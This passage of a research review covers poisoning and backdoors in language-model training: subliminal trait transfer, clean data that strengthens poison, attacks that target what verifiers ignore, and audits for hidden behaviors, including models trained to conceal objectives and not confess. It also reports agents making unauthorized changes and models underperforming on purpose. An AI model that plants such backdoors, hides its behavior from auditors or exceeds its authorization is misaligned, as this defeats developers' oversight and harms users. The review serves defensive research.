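Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the central finding but reports that some models do not show it. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to a model's weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the standing instructions matched those from training, but in only 13.0% without any instructions, close to the original 8.9%.

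Clarke and colleagues did see the effect when they trained all the weights of one small model, although it disappeared in most of those runs as training continued. It therefore seems fair to call the effect "fragile", but calling it "an artifact of LoRA" may go too far. Its dependence on context is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the designer of a backdoor wants a trait that appears only in a particular context.

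Such traits might also pass through reinforcement learning, where the student learns from its own responses, but that is a separate question. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied an intermediate method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and a teacher model scores their tokens. Misalignment passed from teacher to student, and filtering out 15% to 20% of the samples did not prevent it.

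Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, then found the effect in standard GRPO. Their student models wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a language-model judge with a preference for one animal scored the output. The students' preferences shifted toward that animal in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, which would be hard to notice in a conversation.

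Unlike a correct verifier, the judge in these experiments had the trait itself. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favorite animals, the transfer disappeared. Two correct verifiers of the same property always give the same rewards, so their rewards have no such part. This suggests that a correct verifier prevents this kind of transfer, and that a hidden trait would have to enter through the prompts, the environment or the starting model.

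### Clean data can strengthen poison

A cautious developer might test a suspicious batch of examples by training a model on it and looking for bad behavior, or might dilute the batch with a large amount of trustworthy data. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which a model trained on the batch alone shows no bad behavior, but mixing the batch with trustworthy data creates a backdoor.

Their main experiment was a form of subliminal learning, again with supervised fine-tuning. The poison was 5,000 number lists from a teacher instructed to answer in German, and every prompt contained the same cue. None of the lists contained any German. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists from the original model, without the cue, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time when the cue was present and never when it was absent.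 Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model as an explanation. In the poison, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the cue always appear together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with the trait. It tends to attribute the trait to the task, which it then doesn't encounter in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves only the cue to explain it. In the model, the share of the trait that the student shows when it meets the cue in conversation is

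L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the cue. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 0.76. If the clean data has nothing in common with the poison, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03 however much of it there is.

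The experiments followed this pattern fairly well. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced German answers to zero, as did removing the cue. But the model does not explain why 50,000 or more poisoned examples were enough by themselves for one of the two language models.

The effect also appeared in a separate experiment where the poison was visible reward hacking rather than a hidden signal, under an instruction that asked for it. Developers use such instructions in training to keep a model from hacking unasked. After training on this material alone, a model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples replaced about four-fifths of the material, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed near its original level, so tests without the special instruction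 would have missed the change.

Clean data doesn't always matter this much. In the mathematics experiment by Guo and colleagues, the poisoned prompts worked about as well alone (66.5%) as in the mixture (67.1%). Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models and did not test reinforcement learning, but their result undermines a common assumption behind data checks, that one can judge a batch of examples without knowing what else the model will train on.

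### Is this the natural home of poison?

One could conclude that attackers who poison training data would naturally target whatever a correct verifier ignores, because better verification would not stop them there. The studies support this to different degrees, partly because they used different kinds of training.

| Study | How the behavior got in | Type of training | What the reward or filter checked |
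|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Prompts | Reinforcement learning | Right answer |
| Blagoev and colleagues | Other participants' responses | Reinforcement learning | Right answer and format |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Example records | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Task completion |
| Rathbun and colleagues | Simulator | Reinforcement learning on games and robots | Performance in the simulator |
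| Cloud and colleagues | Teacher's outputs | Supervised | Format, in the number experiments |
| Clarke and colleagues | Example responses | Supervised | Format, in the number experiments |
| Kim and Choi | Judge's scores | Reinforcement learning | The judge's own preference |

Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence for the claim, since they used ordinary RLVR and a verifier that worked correctly. A supervised training experiment by Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) also supports it. In *Phantom Transfer*, they hid a favorable attitude in training data, and it took hold in more than 50% of tests when the prompts were open-ended but in under 20% when they left less freedom. This is what one would expect if poisoning works through the choices a task leaves open.

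The most obvious objection is that people can read the prompts and responses. A verifier that ignores harmful text does not hide it, and in the experiment by Guo and colleagues the text appeared openly in rewarded responses. They also acknowledge that their trigger is long, which makes it easier to detect than the short ones common in supervised attacks. A developer who read a sample of responses to the poisoned prompts would very likely notice something wrong.

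Reading every record takes a lot of work, though, and automated screening has had mixed results. Boisvert and colleagues ran four screening models on their poisoned records. When they had edited the records directly, no screener caught more than 8% of them. When the poison came from tampered web pages, one screener caught 69% without a false alarm, but only on the web-browsing data, and it still missed enough records to plant a backdoor. With subliminal learning, there may be nothing for a reader to find. But that evidence comes mostly from supervised training, and researchers have not yet shown that the poison hardest to detect by reading also works under a correct verifier in RLVR.

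A deeper objection is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that occurs. Guo and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and went through the data five times, so 200 poisoned prompts produced 1,000 groups of responses. A behavior that occurs once in 1,000 responses would appear in about eight of those groups. If it produced the only correct answer in its group, that response's advantage would be +2.65, so training could amplify the behavior quickly. A behavior that occurs once in a million responses would have less than a 1% chance of appearing.

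Jailbreaks suit this kind of attack because safety training makes harmful responses rare without eliminating them. Guo and colleagues found that models still gave such responses occasionally when sampled often enough. An attacker who wanted a new behavior, such as sending data to a particular address, could not count on the policy to produce it by chance. Guo and colleagues say their method is for now restricted to general jailbreaks. The other attacks on language models avoided this problem by supplying the behavior directly, either in other participants' responses or through earlier supervised training.

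That suggests a narrower version of the claim. A new behavior is easier to plant in supervised training, because the attacker can write it directly into the examples and needs fewer of them. The behavior has the best chance of surviving the reinforcement learning that follows if it affects only things a correct verifier ignores. An attacker can also still rely on verifier errors, because test suites and language-model judges often accept wrong responses. The copying attacker's advantage is durability, which should matter more as verifiers improve.

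None of these studies documents an attack on a model in production. The researchers planted all the poison, and the language models they attacked through reinforcement learning were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Blagoev and colleagues knew of no active decentralized system that paid its participants, and an attacker would have the most to gain from such a system. A large developer that writes its own prompts and environments would be harder to attack than the pipelines in these experiments, but one that buys them or collects them from the web would be exposed in much the same way.

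## What can find or limit behavior that no verifier checks?

To stop the copying, a developer needs information that the exact verifier's verdicts don't contain. The obvious way to get it is to test for other properties too. Software security research gives the best idea of how much such tests find, because code often does exactly what a user asked and still lets an attacker in.

### Working code that is not secure

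*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task describes what the code must do but never mentions security. Functional tests check the described behavior, and security tests attack the running program. The agent can't see either set. Six leading coding agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks but passed both sets on only 16.4% to 25.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol's two rates were 89.1% and 24.7%, so about 72% of its working programs failed the security tests.

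In one task, the code had to read YAML data files from an uploaded archive. Kimi K3 wrote a version that passed all 14 functional tests and failed all 4 security tests. It used a library's default reader, which creates whatever program objects an uploaded file names. Two other models used a safer reader and passed every test. If S is "the code does what the task describes", a correct verifier would accept the unsafe version too, since it reads ordinary archives properly.

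These rates do not estimate how much everyday code is insecure, because Wu and colleagues favored difficult vulnerabilities. But other benchmarks also show a gap between how often code works and how often it is both working and secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, reports that attacks in the BaxBench benchmark succeeded against around half of the correct programs. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues followed seven model families through three releases each. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did, but none closed the gap.

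The agents produced working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts when the risk was a memory error, but in only 0.7% when the risk was exposing private information. Wu and colleagues explain that a bounds check is part of writing code well, whereas the task description never said who may see which data. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised the share of working, secure programs by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three models and by 1.1 points for a fourth. It hardly helped with private information. A reminder can make a model apply what it knows about security, but a developer has to decide on a policy before anyone can follow it or test for it.

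### Listing what is permitted

A developer can also list the permitted changes and reject everything else. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) takes this approach with agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets. Each of its 201 tasks comes with a set A of changes the user has authorized. A program records the set W of changes the agent made and computes

W \ A,

which is everything in W that is not in A. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also made an unauthorized change. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where the goal counts as met automatically and any change made before asking the user counts as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%.

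In the sorting task, a list that permitted no changes outside the function would catch code that copied the data to a file or sent it over the network, even if nobody had anticipated either route. But the list covers only changes that the system records, so it would miss an insulting comment in the code. It could also miss an exact repeat of a permitted change, because a set counts identical items once. The duplicate payment requests that Abrich planted in AppWorld might therefore pass this check unless the task's goal conditions also counted them.

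### New checks bring new errors

Many of the security tests that Wu and colleagues started from examined a program's text instead of running it. Some accepted vulnerable code if it contained particular comments, so a model trained against them could have learned to write those comments. Experts rewrote the tests. To confirm that the new tests checked behavior, they pasted lines from the official fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required the tests to reject the result.

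The sorting task shows what such an error would do. Suppose the developer adds a check for file writing that catches 54 of the 60 accepted copiers but misses 6 that hide the line well. The verifier now accepts 146 functions, and the share of accepted functions that copy falls from 30% to about 4%. At the optimum of KL-penalized training, the ratio of hidden copiers to clean functions stays at 6 to 140. As acceptance nears 100%, hidden copiers therefore increase from 6 in 1,000 responses to about 41.

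The new check also changes what earns reward. Open copying used to carry no penalty, but now a function that copies keeps its reward only if it hides the copying. Since S includes "writes no files", the 6 are false acceptances, and a policy that learned to hide the line would be exploiting the verifier. This helps the developer, because a stricter check could now expose the 6 by rejecting what the first check accepted.

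A new requirement can also conflict with an old test. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), detailed security requirements caused a model to fail six tasks it had passed without them. In four of the six, the code was stricter than the task required. For example, one program rejected passwords shorter than eight characters, but the test used "pass1". A reward based on those functional tests would train the model away from writing the stricter code.

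For tasks that use rubrics, the equivalent of a security test is a negative criterion. *AMARIS* (2026), a system that revises rubrics during training, gives the example of deducting a point for any response longer than three paragraphs, unless the user asked for a longer one. This criterion could have helped with the medical answers that nearly tripled in length, although a model could still avoid the deduction by writing three very long paragraphs.

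More criteria also give a policy more judgments to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics and tested it on a separate medical benchmark. The training judge's score on that benchmark climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. They reduced this exploitation by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, which keeps the policy from relying on any one of them. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. The method makes existing criteria harder to exploit but doesn't add missing ones.

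Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use ordinary code to check every criterion that code can check. A language model extracts a value from the response without seeing the right answer, and a program compares that value with the right answer. In their audits, this method produced fewer exploitable false acceptances. They also set the whole reward to zero if a response fails an essential criterion or mixes languages. This prevents extra content from making up for a serious fault, as it could under the medical rubrics.

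### Proofs cover only the properties they name

A formal proof holds for every input its statement covers, which no test suite can match. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. One set of proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such a proof rules out a class of faults, but a program with no memory errors can still copy a user's data.

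The named property can also be too weak, as in the cowbell task. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this weakness by running a correct program, replacing its outputs with wrong ones, and counting how many of these false input-output pairs the specification rejects. For example, one function should return the largest number in a list. A specification that requires only that the result be at least as large as every element allows 100 as the answer for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and it rejects one of four false pairs. Also requiring the result to be an element of the list raises the count to three. The remaining pair involves an empty list.

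This would help a developer repair a weak S, but it would not reveal a copier, because the false pairs test only a function's inputs and outputs. The measure also uses the program's own behavior as the standard, so a program with a security hole could score perfectly against a specification that permits the hole.

### Penalizing change in general

Since nobody can list every unwanted effect, one might penalize all effects and let the task reward pay for the necessary ones. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most proposals of this kind as

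R(s) = R_task(s) − λ · d(s, b)

where s is the current state of the world and R_task is the reward the designer wrote. The baseline b is a state for comparison, d measures how far s is from it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The difficulty lies mostly in choosing b and d.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows how a side-effect penalty can fail because of the baseline it uses. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In the paper's sushi restaurant example, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it. If the baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. In another example, the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks,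 then puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent.

Their preferred baseline compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. In their tests, this removed both incentives, but it also removes useful ones. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, so closing it again doesn't reduce the penalty. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, such as when the agent is driving a car.

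The distance measure has its own gaps. Relative reachability, the measure Krakovna and colleagues propose, is

d(s, b) = (1/N) Σ_z max(ρ(b, z) − ρ(s, z), 0)

where the sum runs over all N states z and ρ(s, z) expresses how easily the agent can get from s to z. The penalty grows as the agent loses options, so breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one. But an agent that copies a file can usually delete the copy, so it loses almost no options and pays almost nothing, even if someone has already read the data.

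These experiments used gridworlds. For language-model agents, the list of permitted changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough* serves a similar purpose without a baseline, but someone has to write the list for each task. The KL penalty in RLVR is more similar to the methods in these experiments because it uses the starting model as a baseline, but it penalizes changes in the policy instead of changes in the world.

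### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(k · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the written reward and w* the true one, both given as weights on features of the world. The average is over the behavior ξ that w̃ produces in training, φ(ξ) counts the features encountered in that behavior, and k represents how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*.

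In the paper's example, a designer trains a robot to reach a target over grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. Training included no lava, so the reward the designer wrote is equally consistent with true rewards that differ only in how they value lava. The robot remains unsure about lava, so it plans cautiously and goes around it.

The method suits inputs that don't appear in training. A model using it would treat a payroll prompt the way the robot treats lava. The method is less suited to unscored features that appear openly in training. If the designer could have penalized copying but didn't, the formula counts that as evidence that copying is acceptable, which would be the wrong inference if the designer never looked at the programs. The experiments also used small gridworlds and rewards that are weighted sums of features, and nobody has such a list of features for everything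 a language model might write.

### Comparing the model before and after training

The result on preserved odds suggests another test. It is a proposal that follows from the formula, not an established method. Because accepted responses to a prompt keep their relative odds at the optimum, any feature F that the verifier ignores should satisfy

P_after(F | x, V = 1) = P_before(F | x, V = 1).

A developer could sample responses to the same prompt from the starting model and the trained model, keep the accepted ones, and compare how often F appears. In the sorting task, the rate of copying among accepted functions should stay at 30%, even as the overall rate rises. With 200 accepted functions before training and 900 after, chance alone would rarely make the two rates differ by more than about 7 percentage points. The developer has to compare each prompt separately, because the rate pooled across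 prompts can change even when no single prompt's rate does.

If the rate rose from 30% to 60%, a pass-or-fail reward from a correct verifier could not have favored copying directly. The shift might have an innocent cause, such as drift toward common answers or an update that spread between similar programs. It might also come from another term in the reward, or from prompts or environments that someone had tampered with. Some shift is normal, given the loss of variety that d'Aliberti and colleagues found. A developer would need control runs on trusted data to know how much is normal. A larger shift would be a reason to inspect the training material.

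A model can show no shift and still have a problem. For example, a model that copied code in 30% of its accepted functions both before and after training would pass the test. A model with a backdoor from an earlier stage would also pass, as would one with a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the comparison prompts. The developer must also choose which features to count, and measuring a rare feature requires many samples.

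In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for a hidden behavior without needing its trigger. They briefly train a model on open examples of the suspected behavior, updating only a small share of its adjustable parameters, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden context tends to learn it more fully than one that doesn't. Their score is the strength of the behavior after this training divided by its strength after training without the parameter limit.

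The method distinguished five models with hidden behaviors from matched controls, which ten prompting attacks could not do. It also worked on an ordinary open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely reports having run code. Updating 5% of the parameters recovered 0.64 of that behavior, but none of two other behaviors that a large search had failed to find in the model.

A developer could look for the payroll backdoor by training both the starting model and the trained one on a few hundred functions that write files but don't mention payroll, and seeing which model learns faster. The developer would still have to suspect file writing. A close guess may be enough, since Kane and colleagues detected seven other models using examples that were related to, but not the same as, what those models did. But they had chosen those seven because the models showed their behavior clearly, and they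 did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Auditing without a suspect

In a blind audit, investigators look for unwanted behavior without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it did so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and a few experts.

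In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such exercises repeatable. They planted 14 behaviors across 56 models and trained the models not to confess to them. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| Investigation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus the best tool | 58.0% |
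| Hardest group of models, average over all tools | 22.2% |

The best tool had a second model write many text openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models but did worse than chat alone on the harder ones. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a developer auditing a real model would not know which guess to believe, or whether there was anything to find.

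Chat alone reliably found behaviors that appear in ordinary responses, such as flattery. An investigator who asked for sorting functions and read them would probably also notice copying in 30% of them. The payroll version is more like another planted behavior, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which chat alone rarely uncovered. With a different tool, which had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent found that behavior in 14 of 16 runs on one group of models and 15 of 16 on another. The users the model invented often said they worked at Anthropic. A model with the payroll backdoor might invent users who ask about payroll.

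In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behavior. They create hundreds of variants of one model, each with a known behavior, and train the add-on to report each variant's behavior. With the add-on attached to the AuditBench models, 59% of audits succeeded. That is 6 percentage points above the next-best method in their tests, but only 1 point above the best figure that Sheshadri and colleagues report.

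They also tried the add-on on a copy of the model from the blind audit. It revealed 16 of the model's 52 trained behaviors, compared with 2 without it, but never the objective that connected them. It also raises false alarms. It described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that did this, and in 15.8% of responses from similar models that did not.

In all of these audits, researchers had planted the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behavior may be easier to find than behavior that emerges gradually in training. But they also trained their models to hide it, and a policy that drifted into copying would have no particular reason to hide the copying.

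### Knowing where the training material came from

Investigators can find such behavior more easily if they can also read the model's training data. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, a random sample of 100 training prompts would have contained at least one poisoned prompt about 92% of the time. Reading a sample therefore takes little effort and is a fairly strong defense against poison that a reader can recognize, but it doesn't help against number lists that carry a hidden trait.

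For that kind of poison, a record of where each prompt and environment came from is more useful. With this record, a developer could leave out one supplier at a time, retrain a small model on everything else, and look for behavior that disappears. Clean data can strengthen poison, so the test should remove each supplier from the full mixture rather than examine its material alone. With ten suppliers, this takes eleven training runs, including one on the full mixture for comparison. A small model might also fail to show an effect that appears in a large one.

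Environments need inspection as well. Wu and colleagues removed anything from theirs that would give away the answer, including old copies of the code and the project's history. As a control, they ran each task once with the official repair, which had to pass both sets of tests, and once with the environment untouched, which had to fail both. These controls catch faulty verdicts and leaked answers, but a tampered simulator that returned correct verdicts could pass them. A developer could detect that kind of tampering by replaying the same actions in a trusted copy and comparing what happens, but only if the replay included whatever triggers the altered behavior.

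None of this helps if the fault was already in the starting model, so the record has to cover earlier training stages too. A developer who downloads a starting model usually has no such record.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Some backdoors may be impossible to find in practice. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who hires someone else to train a classifier. The dishonest trainer starts with a normal model h and builds a second one, h′, using a digital signature scheme. Such a scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public procedure for checking signatures. The trainer reads each input x as a message m followed by a possible signature σ:

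h′(x) = the trainer's chosen output, if σ is a valid signature of m; otherwise h(x).

Anyone with the secret key can sign an input and control the result. Without the key, finding even one input on which h and h′ differ would require forging a signature, which is infeasible if the scheme is secure. The before-and-after comparison would therefore miss this backdoor, even if an auditor had unlimited access to the original model's answers.

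This guarantee applies only to auditors who submit inputs and read outputs. Someone who examined the model itself might notice the mechanism that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction that hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete network and the training data. The training method starts by drawing random numbers, and the dishonest trainer draws them from a slightly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof covers simple models built on random features, including networks with one hidden layer, but not the large transformers behind today's language models.

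The first construction could work with a language model because it treats the original model as a black box. A company that offered a model only through an online service could add the signature check, and customers could not find it by querying the model. But in both constructions the attacker is the trainer. Someone who only contributes prompts to an RLVR run can't install a signature check and would have to get the policy to learn one from examples.

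The theorem means that no amount of questioning can certify that a model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor. It does not explain why developers miss ordinary unconstrained behavior, since the copiers in the sorting task are easy to recognize once someone reads the code. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss disabling a backdoor without finding it, by adding noise to each input. With a language model, a customer could have another program reword every prompt, which would destroy an exact signature, but a backdoor triggered by the subject of payroll would still work.
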